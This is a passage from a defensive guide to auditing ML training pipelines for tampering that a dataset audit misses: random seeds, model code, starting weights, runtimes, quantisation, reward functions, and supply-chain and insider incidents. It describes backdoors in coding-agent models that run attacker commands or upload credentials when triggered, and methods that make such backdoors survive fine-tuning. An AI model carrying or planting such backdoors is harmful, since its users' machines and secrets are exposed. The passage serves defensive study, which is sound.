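The random number generator needs its own entry because an attacker who controls it may not have to touch the loader or the augmentation library. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) traced where machine-learning software uses random numbers. They found them in batching, augmentation, the split between training and test data, the initial weights, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to keep it from memorising the examples. An attacker who controls dropout could keep the network from learning certain categories properly,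 and one who controls the initial weights could slow training or make the model less accurate without knowing anything about the training data.

Not all of this requires a malicious library. Prabhu and colleagues found that popular frameworks differ in how they generate random numbers and set seeds, and that some practices are insecure, such as deriving the seed from a fixed string or the system time. An outsider may be able to guess such a seed.

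The RNGGuard tool searches a library's source code for functions that use random numbers. When the program runs, RNGGuard replaces the insecure functions with versions that meet a stated policy. It can also run statistical tests on the numbers as the program produces them, such as comparing their distribution with the expected one. These tests are useful when the auditor cannot get the source code, but they slow training significantly unless the developer runs them selectively or in the background.

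Statistical tests should catch a broken generator, but they are weaker against an attacker who generates a thousand properly random shuffles and keeps the most useful one. That shuffle will probably pass any ordinary test of randomness, and it will also match its seed. The auditor should therefore ask who chose the seed and when. A developer could prevent this kind of selection by finalizing the code and data before taking the seed from a public lottery draw.

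### Code that comes with the model

The batch next passes through the network. For a common design, the code that defines the network comes from a widely used library, but newer language models often come with their own code files, which a user must run to load the weights. Li and colleagues hid their password-stealing attack in such files.

Such files are common. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require permission to run these files. They also cite a survey that counted more than 45,000 repositories with automatically executed model code on five platforms, none of which isolates the code while it runs.

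A developer watching the training loss may see no sign of this attack, because the altered code added to the gradient but reported only the loss on the company's own text. The reported loss could still drift from that of a clean run as the weights changed, but a company with no clean run for comparison would have no reason to notice.

A dataset auditor would find the company's text exactly as the company wrote it. The audit could still help, because if the auditor found the passwords and had them removed, there would be nothing for this attack to steal. The code would still be compromised and could carry out a different attack.

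To find the change itself, the auditor can compare the downloaded files with an implementation that someone has already reviewed. The auditor can also run the same batch through both versions, starting from the same weights. If the gradients differ by more than rounding error, one version is doing something extra. But the test batch has to contain the kind of text that triggers the added code. Li and colleagues' code acted only on text that looked like a secret, so a batch of ordinary prose might show no difference.

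### Starting weights

The gradient from the cat photograph changes weights that already have values, and those values are not always random. Many developers download a trained model and fine-tune it (continue training it) on their own data. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Cursor's coding model Composer 2, which started from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. An audit of the new data does not cover what the model learned before fine-tuning.

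In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models for coding agents, which read files and run commands on a user's machine. When the agent read something containing the trigger, the model issued the attacker's command as a standard tool call, and the surrounding software ran it. The attack worked up to 96.2% of the time. Planting the backdoor made the models worse at coding, but further training restored most or all of the lost ability. Some compromised models outperformed the clean baseline on standard tests, so a buyer comparing scores might have preferred them.

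According to Syros and colleagues, no established procedure can certify that a downloaded checkpoint (a saved set of weights) is free of backdoors. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead to an attacker's code running on the user's machine. A dataset audit can help only with the datasets.

An attacker may not need training data at any stage. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that its researchers planted in a capable agent model by editing fewer than ten neurons. Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that the technique requires no retraining. Even a complete audit of the original developer's training data would therefore miss the backdoor. Defenders are better placed against this attack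 than against most others in the inventory, because Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents can identify the anomalous edits. If the publisher's original weights are available, comparing them directly with the model's weights should also show which ones were changed. That comparison is much less useful for a fine-tuned model, since fine-tuning can change most of the weights.

#### Whether further training removes an inherited backdoor

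Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor in a downloaded model without removing it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents with a backdoor that uploaded a file of credentials to the attacker when a piece of code contained a short trigger comment. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After further training by reinforcement learning, the rates were 20% and 8%. None of the 100 inputs without the trigger activated the backdoor at any point checked during reinforcement learning, so ordinary use would probably not have revealed it.

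They then acted as the attacker and tried to make the backdoor survive later training. Before releasing the model, and without access to the developer's data, they strengthened the backdoor and trained it so that its gradients conflicted less with those of ordinary fine-tuning. In the smaller model, the strengthened backdoor still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. In the larger model, the figures were 37% and 36%.

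Results for image classifiers are similarly uneven. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that after 20 epochs of fine-tuning on about 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time in two network designs, but its success rate fell from 93.5% to 40.3% in a third, ResNet-18. On photographs of house numbers, the ResNet-18 backdoor's success rate fell to 3.1%. One network's accuracy on ordinary images recovered almost completely after a single epoch, which a developer might take as a sign that fine-tuning had fixed the model.

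Some developers go further and train a fresh network, the student, to imitate the downloaded one on clean data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that backdoors from earlier attacks almost disappear in this process. The paper also introduces a backdoor that survives, because it uses internal features that the downloaded network also relies on for ordinary images. The student has to learn those features to imitate the network on ordinary images, and it acquires the backdoor along with them.

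Fine-tuning can reactivate a backdoor. In *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), the attacker plants a backdoor in an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers for other models to use, and suppresses it before release. The backdoor becomes active again when a customer fine-tunes the encoder, so even careful tests can miss it if the customer runs them only before fine-tuning.

Clean training therefore offers some protection against an attacker who did not plan for it, but an auditor should not assume that it removes a compromise. The stronger evidence concerns the checkpoint's origin: its hash, the supplier's training records, and whatever the supplier can show about its own code and machines. Gathering this evidence amounts to a second inventory for the run that produced the starting weights, and perhaps a third if that run began from someone else's model.

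### Compilers and runtimes

The training code describes calculations in general terms. A compiler translates them into instructions for a particular chip, often merging or reordering steps to save time, and the runtime then executes those instructions.

The malicious add-on by Rahaman and colleagues worked inside the runtime. Besides the attack that relied on one marked image, they built one that needs no change to the dataset. In this second attack, the add-on uses its own tiny neural network to recognise members of a chosen group as they pass through training, and flips their labels in memory while the labels on disk stay correct.

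How much an add-on can access depends on the framework. In the training version of ONNX Runtime, an add-on can read and change gradients after they are computed and before the weights are updated. PyTorch gives add-ons less access and requires them to attach through documented hooks, which an auditor can at least list. A plug-in for TensorRT, which runs trained models, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

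A signed package can be exactly what its publisher released and still tamper with gradients, so checking signatures is not enough. Rahaman and colleagues ran five malware scanners on their add-on, and none flagged it. They attribute this to the scanners' public rule sets, which do not yet cover attacks on machine-learning runtimes, so better rules may help.

An auditor can list the extensions that were active during training and repeat a few updates on a second runtime without them. The results will not match exactly, even without tampering, because computers round after each operation and the order of operations therefore affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A compiler that reorders sums for speed will cause many such differences. The auditor has to decide how large a difference is worth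 investigating, and a patient attacker may be able to stay below that limit.

A compiler can also change a trained model's answers through rounding. If the model assigns two categories almost equal probability for some image, a difference in the last digits can change which one ranks first. An attacker who knows which compiler a customer uses could try to build a model whose trigger works only after that compiler has processed it, even if nobody has tampered with the compiler. The auditor should therefore test the compiled model as well as the original.

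### Conversion to lower precision

By now the cat photograph has had its effect on the weights, and training is complete. Before release, however, many developers quantise the model, which means rounding each weight to the nearest point on a coarse grid. The rounded weights can be stored with fewer digits, so the model takes less memory and runs faster.

When quantisation rounds weights to a grid with steps of 0.1, 0.149 becomes 0.1 and 0.151 becomes 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 becomes fifty times larger. An attacker who controls training could place many weights just above or below rounding boundaries, so that they have no unusual effect until quantisation changes them. Rance and colleagues cite a 2021 demonstration by Ma and colleagues in which a backdoor stayed dormant until quantisation activated it.

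A dataset audit can't check this step, because it uses no training data. The auditor can check that nobody swapped the model during conversion by repeating the conversion with the same software and comparing hashes. But if the backdoor was dormant in the original weights, an untampered conversion will activate it every time, and the hashes will match. The auditor would also have to test the converted model, ideally on the same inputs as the original, and investigate any differences in their outputs.

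### The inventory as a table

The table lists the components roughly in the order the photograph passes through them. The last two rows apply to reinforcement learning, in which software scores the model's own attempts at a task instead of comparing its output with a stored label.

| Component | What the dataset audit shows | Evidence that would show a change |
|---|---|---|
| Batch order | The right files with the right labels | A logged order that the declared seed does not reproduce |
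| Augmentation | The files before the code alters them | The source code; wrong labels in saved batches; logged settings that do not match the seed |
| Random numbers | Nothing about the generator or the seed | Review of the generator's code; statistical tests; a record of who chose the seed and when |
| Model code | The developer's own data, unchanged | Differences from a reviewed implementation, in the files or in the gradients |
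| Loss computation | Clean data and a poison rate of zero | The source code; a recording of the inputs and labels that reach the loss |
| Starting weights | Only the data added since the download | The supplier's hashes and training records; comparison with the original weights |
| Compiler and runtime | Correct labels on disk | A list of active extensions; different updates on a second runtime |
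| Lower-precision conversion | Nothing, since the step uses no training data | A different file when the auditor repeats the conversion; different answers before and after it |
| Reward function | The tasks, but not the scores | Different scores when reviewed code marks the saved attempts again |
| Task environment | The stored tasks and tests, if there are any | Changed hashes of the environment's files; different responses when the auditor replays saved actions |

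A developer can do some of these checks in minutes, such as hashing the starting weights and listing the runtime extensions. Logging every augmentation setting takes more planning, and nobody can reconstruct the log afterwards from the dataset alone.

### Reinforcement learning

In supervised training, a stored label determines which answer training makes more likely. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks, the model attempts them, and code called the reward function scores each attempt. Training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts do not exist until the run begins, and they depend on what the model has learned so far.

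Zhan and colleagues trained their agents this way on 1,600 software tasks. An attempt that fixed the problem earned a reward of 1. One that changed the program without fixing the problem earned a partial score based on its similarity to a reference solution, and one that changed nothing earned 0. A dataset auditor could check the task descriptions and reference solutions, but code determined whether an attempt succeeded and how similar it was to the reference.

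A small change to that code can redirect the training. GRPO, the algorithm that Zhan and colleagues used, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose four attempts score 1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0. The average is 0.4, so training reinforces only the first attempt. Then someone alters the reward function to give full marks to any program containing a particular security flaw, which the third attempt contains. The scores become 1, 0.3, 1 and 0, with an average of 0.575. Training now reinforces the flawed attempt as strongly as the one that solved the task, even though every task description and reference solution is still correct.

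These numbers are invented, but the method of Syros and colleagues does include an optional adjustment to the reward that changes how reliably the backdoor works. Their attacker ran the whole training process. An attacker inside an honest company could try to get the same effect by changing only the reward code.

The task environment, the software in which the model acts, needs the same scrutiny. It might be a virtual machine containing a program to repair, a command line and a set of tests. The environment supplies everything the model reads after its first move, and in coding tasks its tests often determine the score. If someone altered the test runner to always report success, an untouched reward function would give full marks to wrong answers. An attacker could also insert a trigger into the text the environment supplies to the model.

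The developer's own charts are weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In the larger model that Zhan and colleagues trained, the average reward rose during reinforcement learning while performance on a separate set of coding tasks fell slightly, and the inherited backdoor kept working throughout. Nobody had tampered with the reward in that experiment, so a rising reward can fail to reflect real progress even when the code is uncompromised.

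Before the run, an auditor can read the reward function, check the tests and hash the environment's files. Afterwards, the most useful record is a complete set of saved attempts with their scores. Rescoring a sample of these attempts with a reviewed copy of the reward function will reveal any scores in the sample that altered code inflated. It would not expose a test runner that wrote false results into the saved record. To detect that, the auditor has to replay the saved actions in a clean copy of the environment and see whether the tests give the same results.

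The saved attempts need to include what the model read as well as what it wrote. Training code commonly computes the loss only on the text the model wrote and treats the environment's responses as context. An archive that kept only the text used in the loss would omit those responses, where an attacker using the environment would have put the trigger.

If the developer did not save the model's attempts, the auditor cannot recover them from the task list. Running the model again would produce different attempts unless the auditor could reproduce the weights and random numbers at each step. If a neural network assigned the scores, as is common when no test can decide whether an answer is good, reading the reward code will not show how the network scores answers. The auditor also has to inventory that network's starting weights, training data and training code.

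## Judging how likely a compromise is

The inventory lists the places where an attacker could change what a model learns, but few auditors have time to examine all of them equally closely. To set priorities, an auditor needs some idea of how likely each kind of tampering is. For a backdoor planted through code, the probability has three parts:

Pr(backdoor) = Pr(access) × Pr(attempt | access) × Pr(success | attempt)

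Access here means being able to run or change code in the training pipeline. Experiments such as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's suggest that a skilled attacker with such access has a good chance of planting a backdoor successfully. An auditor can learn something about access from recorded incidents, but much less about how often someone with access tries to plant one.

### Malicious packages

PyTorch Lightning is a widely used library that runs the training loop for PyTorch models. On 30 April 2026 its maintainers announced that attackers had put malicious code into official releases on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which most Python programmers install libraries. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reproduces their advisory, which identifies the releases as versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3. When the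 maintainers last updated the advisory, on 12 May, they still did not know how the attackers had gained access.

According to Paganini (2026), in *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security*, the update's malicious code ran as soon as a program imported the library. It started a background process, downloaded more software, and searched the machine for browser passwords, GitHub tokens and cloud service keys. It also let the attackers run any command. Microsoft's security software detected and blocked the code on some machines.

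The maintainers don't give a number of downloads or victims, and neither does GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), a copy of the advisory updated in June. The best indication of exposure is Microsoft's statement, quoted by Paganini, that it had seen activity on "a small number of devices". The true number could be higher, because Microsoft was still investigating containers, the isolated software environments in which training often runs. The library's total download count is a poor substitute because it includes safe versions and repeated automatic installations. Paganini mentions only version 2.6.3, so an auditor who relied on that article to search installation logs would miss the other bad release.

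A dataset audit could not have revealed any of this, because the malicious code did not have to modify the training data. The maintainers told anyone who had installed either version to assume that the environment might be compromised, replace all credentials and rebuild affected systems from a clean state. They gave no advice about models trained in the meantime, but an auditor should still ask about them, because the malicious code ran with the same permissions as the training job.

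An attacker had already used this method in December 2022 against programmers installing PyTorch's nightly test versions, which depended on a package called torchtriton. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) explains that PyTorch kept the real package on its own index, and that the attacker uploaded another with the same name to PyPI. The installer gave PyPI priority by default, so it downloaded the attacker's version, which copied usernames, environment variables (where programmers often store keys) and files from the user's home directory. Again, the attack did not depend on the training data. Attackers have since compromised other AI software. In March 2026, two versions of the model gateway LiteLLM contained malicious code, according to Tencent's *The LiteLLM Poisoning Incident with 480 Million Downloads* (2026).

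Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, also describe configuration mistakes in TensorFlow's automated build system that would have let an attacker produce malicious releases of the framework. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded.

Outsiders can evidently get code into the environments where developers train models. Smith and Ingram argue that attackers are moving from conventional goals, such as theft, towards manipulating what AI systems do. Neither their torchtriton example nor the Lightning compromise supports this, because the attackers in both cases wanted credentials.

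Stolen credentials can lead to a compromised model even after the company has removed the bad package. If a stolen GitHub token allows edits to the training code, the thief could use it weeks later. An auditor who learns that a developer installed one of these versions should find out when the developer replaced the credentials, and review every change to the training code between the installation and that date.

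### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has accused one of its interns of tampering with training. The company, the intern and former colleagues have given substantially different accounts, and rumours have exaggerated the damage.

In October 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with a research project's training runs. Posts on social media had claimed that the interference involved 8,000 graphics processors and cost as much as $10 million. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported that the company called such figures "seriously exaggerated" and said its commercial projects and large models were unaffected. The article's headline nevertheless presented the $10 million in damages as fact.

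ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. It alleged that Tian had tampered with code in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. Tian repeatedly denied involvement at the time, according to the technology news site TechNode. Mo and Goh of Reuters note that the details of the alleged sabotage came from an internal ByteDance memo cited by a state-owned newspaper.

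The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology, according to the Chinese news portal ifeng (*被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧*, 2026). Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian also forfeited his wages, according to another ifeng report (*被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？*, 2026). ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The finding of breach does not by itself establish which files Tian changed, or for how long.

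In a podcast that month, Tian admitted stopping or stalling another intern's training jobs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program that GPT had helped him write. He said he did it because the other intern had been shutting down colleagues' work, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

Within a day, former colleagues published a long statement, which several of them backed by name. They allege that the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024 and affected at least two projects. *双面田柯宇* (2026), a summary of the statement by the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports their claim that Tian altered PyTorch itself on the team's machines. Some of the alleged changes scrambled the order of the data. Others enlarged the gradients while the monitoring charts showed normal values, or made some machines update the weights in the wrong direction. Huxiu stresses that this is one side's account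 and that Tian had not publicly answered the detailed claims.

Tian's colleagues say they found the tampering by luck. On 30 July, while investigating a failing run, a team member noticed odd changes to the data-loading code in a container on one machine. According to ifeng, the login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. The next day colleagues found a collection of scripts in Tian's personal directory. By then, they say, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle had worked around the clock in shifts for weeks, and Tian had attended the meetings where they discussed what to check next. If so, Tian could follow the whole investigation. An auditor who suspects an insider should share the findings with as few people as possible.

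Reading the project's code might not have helped either. *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned report from December 2024, alleges that Tian made the changes inside containers, where Git, which records code changes, did not track them.

Most of the alleged changes would also have been invisible to a dataset audit, because they affected how the software used the data. A possible exception is the earliest alleged attack, on LlamaGen, a project that trained a model to generate images from text. LlamaGen learned from features, which are numbers that a separate language model had computed from each caption. In Huxiu's account, the sabotage added noise to the saved features in a way that left their usual summary statistics unchanged. An auditor could have detected this by recomputing some of the features with a clean copy of the language model, but not by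 checking only the images and captions. An earlier Huxiu article, *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026), reports instead that the noise was added to the language model's weights. In that case, comparing the weights with the publisher's hash would have revealed the change. Both articles report that the trouble ended when the project's lead downloaded a fresh copy of the weights.

### From access to a backdoor

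None of these incidents is a confirmed case of someone planting a backdoor in a production model through its training code. The malicious packages stole credentials. The ByteDance allegations describe sabotage that made training fail, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the model works well enough for someone to release it.

An auditor can therefore learn almost nothing about the middle part of the probability, how often someone with access attempts a backdoor, from a handful of incidents in which the attackers wanted something else. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 5% chance that an attacker gains access to a pipeline and that 90% of attempted backdoors work. If 2% of attackers with access attempt one, the risk is 0.09%. If half of them do, it is 2.25%, or 25 times as high.

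The model's intended use is probably a better guide to how likely a compromise is. An attacker could gain a great deal from a hidden flaw in a model that approves payments or writes code for thousands of companies. An attacker would gain very little from a similar flaw in an internal experiment, although a rival colleague might still want the experiment to fail.

### Whether data is the easier route

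An attacker who wants a backdoor can also poison the data, and the two routes require different access:

| Route | Access the attacker needs | What may stop or expose the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Public web data | The ability to publish or edit pages that developers collect | Data filters; later training that weakens the backdoor |
| Private training data | Permission to change stored files, or a job labelling them | A dataset audit |
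| Public software package | Control of a release, or a name that the installer confuses with the real one | Security software; maintainers who withdraw the package |
| A company's own training code | An employee's account or a stolen key | Code review; the record of changes |
| Shared training machines | A login with permission to alter installed software | Login records; comparison with a clean installation |

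Smith and Ingram write that cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature, provided the attacker already has access. For an outsider, getting that access may be the hardest part. Poisoning public data requires no break-in, and 250 documents were enough for the simple backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, though a more useful one may need many more. There are also many potential victims. Smith and Ingram point out that most organisations depend on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling their own is difficult and expensive.

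Data poisoning may still be easier for outsiders than altering the training code, though not necessarily more reliable. Someone who plants text on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect it, that it will get past the filters, or that the backdoor will survive later training. An attacker who alters the training code avoids the first two problems and can add the trigger to every batch.

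An insider, such as an engineer who can already edit the training code or log in to the machines, doesn't need to break in and may find it easier to change a few lines than to get poisoned files past a dataset audit. The same is true of someone who has stolen a working key. The ByteDance case suggests that companies should take insiders seriously even if only Tian's own version is accurate, because Tian admits to interfering several times with a colleague's training jobs.

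The source of the data therefore affects where an auditor should look first. If a model learned from text that anyone on the internet could have written, the auditor should spend much of the audit looking for poisoning. If it learned only from a company's own closely guarded records, outsiders have no easy way to poison them. The training code then becomes a relatively more attractive target, and the auditor should spend more of the audit on it.

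### Why a lack of known cases is weak evidence

How much the lack of a confirmed training-code backdoor in a production model should reassure an auditor depends on how likely such a backdoor is to be discovered.

The recorded incidents were comparatively easy to notice. Companies run security software designed to catch programs that steal passwords, and the ByteDance team investigated because its training runs kept failing. A good backdoor gives neither warning, because training appears to go well and the malicious code may never need to contact an outside server. If the former colleagues' account is accurate, a team of specialists took months to trace sabotage that was visibly ruining their work, and they might never have searched for sabotage that left the results looking normal.

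A rough calculation shows how little can be learned from silence. Suppose that 5% of organisations examine their training code closely enough to have a chance of finding a backdoor, that they find half of those present, and that they make half of their discoveries public. Each backdoor then has a 1.25% chance of becoming known. If there had been 20 independent cases, the chance that the public had heard of none of them would be

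(1 − 0.0125)²⁰ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. Someone who had thought 20 cases and no cases equally likely should, after hearing of none, still put the chance of 20 at about 44%. If every organisation looked, each backdoor would have a 25% chance of becoming known, and the same silence would cut that 44% to about 0.3%.

The rates are again invented, and the true share of organisations that look could be higher or lower than 5%. A complete lack of reports would still be good evidence against hundreds of backdoors, because with the same 5%, the chance of hearing nothing after 500 cases would be only about 0.2%. It would be only weak evidence against a few backdoors, which is the possibility that worries an auditor vouching for one valuable model.

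### Where to start

The easiest checks are based on known incidents. An auditor can search the installation logs of every machine used in training for the compromised versions of PyTorch Lightning and other packages. This may take only minutes if the logs exist. A list of everyone who could log in to those machines or replace the installed libraries, including interns and contractors, is also useful.

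Unexplained failures deserve more attention than they usually get. Large training runs crash often, usually for reasons that have nothing to do with an attacker. But if the engineers fixed a problem by reinstalling a library or downloading fresh weights, and never learned what was wrong with the old copy, the auditor should ask whether anyone kept that copy and, if so, compare it with the publisher's version.

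Looking for a deliberate backdoor in the code takes much longer, and the auditor has to justify the time by what an attacker could gain from the model and how many people could have changed it. If the model has access to money, private records or other companies' software, the search may be justified even when the installation logs and login records show nothing suspicious.

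## Auditing the training code

The auditor first establishes exactly which code ran, because reviewing the wrong code shows nothing about the model. The auditor then reads the changes that could affect what the model learned, tests the code's numerical results, and checks the code's behaviour during the training run.

### Establishing which code ran

Most developers keep their code in Git, which gives each saved state of the code, called a commit, its own hash. The auditor should take this hash from the training job's records, since the developer's current copy may have changed after the run. The hash does not cover edits that nobody committed, such as those alleged at ByteDance. These edits are also absent from the image from which the container started, so the auditor needs hashes of the files in the container as it ran to rule them out.

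A commit also covers only the developer's own code, which is usually a small part of what runs. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, MLSys 2025) reports that the Transformers library has 305 direct and indirect dependencies, compared with 14 for the general-purpose library requests. The auditor should record an exact version and a file hash for each package. A looser requirement, such as "PyTorch Lightning 2.6 or later", would have allowed both malicious releases of April 2026.

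Software can do part of this work. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check language-model training before long runs. One check requires the software installed for a job to match exactly the versions that the training framework declares, because an outdated library can change results without causing an error. But the declared versions may also have faults. In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested five models on three frameworks and found 61 problems, 27 of them in packages that the frameworks depend on.

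### Reading the changes

Once the version is settled, the auditor looks for the last version that a trusted person reviewed and reads every change since. If nobody ever reviewed one, the auditor has to read all the relevant code. The parts to read first are those that load and transform the data, compute the loss or the reward, calculate and apply gradients, and save or load checkpoints.

Checkpoint code is easy to overlook because it does no training. When Wen and colleagues loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b into one framework, the conversion code swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in each of 32 sub-networks. The matrices were square, so no shape check failed. Training started at a loss of 17.08, compared with 1.48 for a correctly loaded model, but the loss then fell as usual and the run passed the system's checks for stable training. An AI agent found the mistake by reading the conversion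 code.

Reading only these parts is not enough. All the packages in a Python program share the same memory, and Gao and colleagues show that a package, once imported, can replace functions and settings elsewhere in the program. In one of their examples, a minor dependency redefines a setting in an image library, so a developer who selects a safe method of shrinking images gets an unsafe one. This leaves the model open to a known attack on image resizing, even though the developer's own code is unchanged and still specifies the safe method.

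Conventional security tools watch for suspicious network traffic and sensitive requests to the operating system. Code like this produces neither, so it looks innocuous to them. Most of the examples weaken a model in use, after training, but a package that the training program imports has the same access to the loss function.

Gao and colleagues recommend searching the source code of every direct and indirect dependency for places where it overwrites another package's variables. Packages rarely do this, so the search should produce a fairly short list for an auditor to read. The auditor has to know machine learning as well as security, because changing the resizing method looks harmless to anyone who has not heard of the attack. If a package contains obfuscated code, the auditor also has to run it and observe what it changes.

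### Whether the maintainers have already looked

An auditor with 305 packages to examine might hope that the maintainers of popular libraries have already done some of the work. Gao and colleagues collected 549,635 issues and pull requests (proposed code changes) from the 50 most popular deep-learning projects on GitHub to find out how much attention maintainers pay to supply-chain attacks. GPT-3.5 picked out the ones that might mention a safeguard against these attacks, and GPT-4 then identified the safeguard. Two security researchers checked a sample of 200 by hand. By their judgement, the method found 97.8% of the relevant discussions, and 78.9% of those it flagged were relevant.

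| Project | Issues and pull requests | Share that mention a safeguard | Share of closed security pull requests that maintainers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 119,366 | 1.40% | 64.2% |
| TensorFlow | 60,711 | 1.83% | 80.5% |
| Keras | 18,293 | 0.87% | 60.0% |
| Transformers | 28,867 | 3.06% | 84.2% |
| PyTorch Lightning | 17,225 | 4.31% | 88.5% |

The basic frameworks generally had lower shares than the projects built on top of them. PyTorch's maintainers rejected two proposals to drop optional dependencies, although the contributor had explained that this would reduce the risk of supply-chain attacks. The most widely discussed safeguard was fixing exact package versions, which came up at least ten times in each of 21 of the 50 projects, mostly because developers wanted reproducible results. Isolating code came up that often in only six projects, and a process for vetting code in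 only two.

The 50 most popular Linux projects had a similar spread of percentages to the machine-learning projects. Gao and colleagues argue that machine-learning projects need a higher standard because they have more dependencies and face additional kinds of attack.

The share of discussions is only a rough measure of how careful a project is. PyTorch's 1.4% amounts to 1,668 discussions, and maintainers may review code thoroughly without writing about supply-chain attacks. A high share also does not offer much protection. PyTorch Lightning ranked eighth of the 50, but attackers compromised its releases about a year and a half after the study collected its data. An auditor should therefore not treat a library's popularity or its maintainers' interest in security as a substitute for reviewing its code.

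### How much a clean review is worth

Neither people nor AI reviewers find planted faults in machine-learning code reliably enough for a clean review to prove that the code is uncompromised. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has compromised the code, and a reviewer would catch half of all compromises. If the reviewer finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A second, equally good reviewer who also finds nothing would cut it to about 0.25%, but only if the two reviewers' misses are independent. Two copies of the same AI model probably miss many of the same faults.

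An auditor can roughly estimate the reviewers' success rate by planting known faults in a private copy of the code and counting how many the reviewers find. The estimate applies only to the kinds of faults the auditor thought to plant.

Running the code catches many problems that reading it misses. Wen and colleagues found 61 problems, of which their AI agent first found only three by reading the code. This isn't a fair test of code review, since the problems were accidental and the agent was reading to set up other checks, but it suggests that an auditor who only reads the code will miss many problems.

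### Testing values as well as shapes

A software project's automated tests can miss an altered loss. In 2021 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov examined the tests in the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub (fairseq, Transformers and fast.ai). The tests checked only the shape of the loss, such as whether it was a single number, and not its value. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's own altered code also returned a single number, so it would have passed. They mention that exact values are hard to test because results on graphics processors vary with the hardware and with randomness.

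Transformers now has much broader tests. Hugging Face's *Writing model tests*, part of the library's documentation, describes a system that generates more than 100 tests for each model. These tests still check output shapes, but they also check whether every weight receives a gradient and whether a text model can memorise a small batch. Slower tests load a real trained model and compare its outputs with stored values. Because outputs can vary with hardware, developers can store separate values for different graphics processors.

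These tests would probably miss a backdoor in the loss computation. The stored values are for a trained model's outputs at inference, so an altered loss would not affect them. The memorisation test runs the training code, but it requires only that the model learn the batch, which it would probably also do under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. The standard test classes for models that handle images or audio along with text omit the training test. If the developer uses fairseq or fast.ai, the auditor should check those libraries' current tests, since the 2021 finding may be out of date.

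The auditor can write a better test by calculating the loss independently. For a classifier, this means running a batch through the model and applying the −log *p* formula to its outputs. If the independent figure is 1.5, the training code should also return 1.5, apart from rounding. Suppose the code instead mixes in a backdoor loss of 4.0, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It will return

0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 4.0 = 2.25

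and the test will fail. The auditor should compare gradients too, because the password-stealing code that Li and colleagues built reported an honest loss while adding to the gradient.

Gradients never match exactly, so the auditor has to choose a tolerance. Wen and colleagues base theirs on measured noise. They run one training step in the framework and the same step in a separate reference implementation, and for each group of weights they calculate

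*s* = ‖*g* − *g*ᵣ‖ / ‖*g*ᵣ‖

where *g* is the framework's gradient and *g*ᵣ is the reference gradient. They then measure how much the gradient varies when they repeat an identical run, and how much it changes when the reference uses less precise arithmetic. The test fails if *s* is more than four times the larger of these two figures. Among the runs they examined, those with no known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and those that failed because of a known defect reached at least 4.35 times.

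The margin between 3.44 and 4.35 is narrow. A backdoor loss added to the whole batch would probably push *s* well above the limit, although nobody tested the method on a backdoor.

A value test also needs a reference that does not share the code under suspicion. *Testing a New Model for Transformers v5*, from the documentation of the VeOmni training framework, describes a test that compares short training runs on different arrangements of processors and passes if the loss and gradient size agree across all of them. This is a good way to find mistakes in dividing up the work, but an altered loss function would change every run in the same way, so the results would still agree. Plumbline has a similar weakness when the framework runs the same published model code as the reference. Li and colleagues hid their attack in that kind of file, so the auditor should use a reference implementation from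 another source.

No single test can show that training code is correct. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that the right result depends on the function, its inputs and the context in which the program calls it. The auditor therefore has to write a separate test for each component.

### How long accidental errors survive

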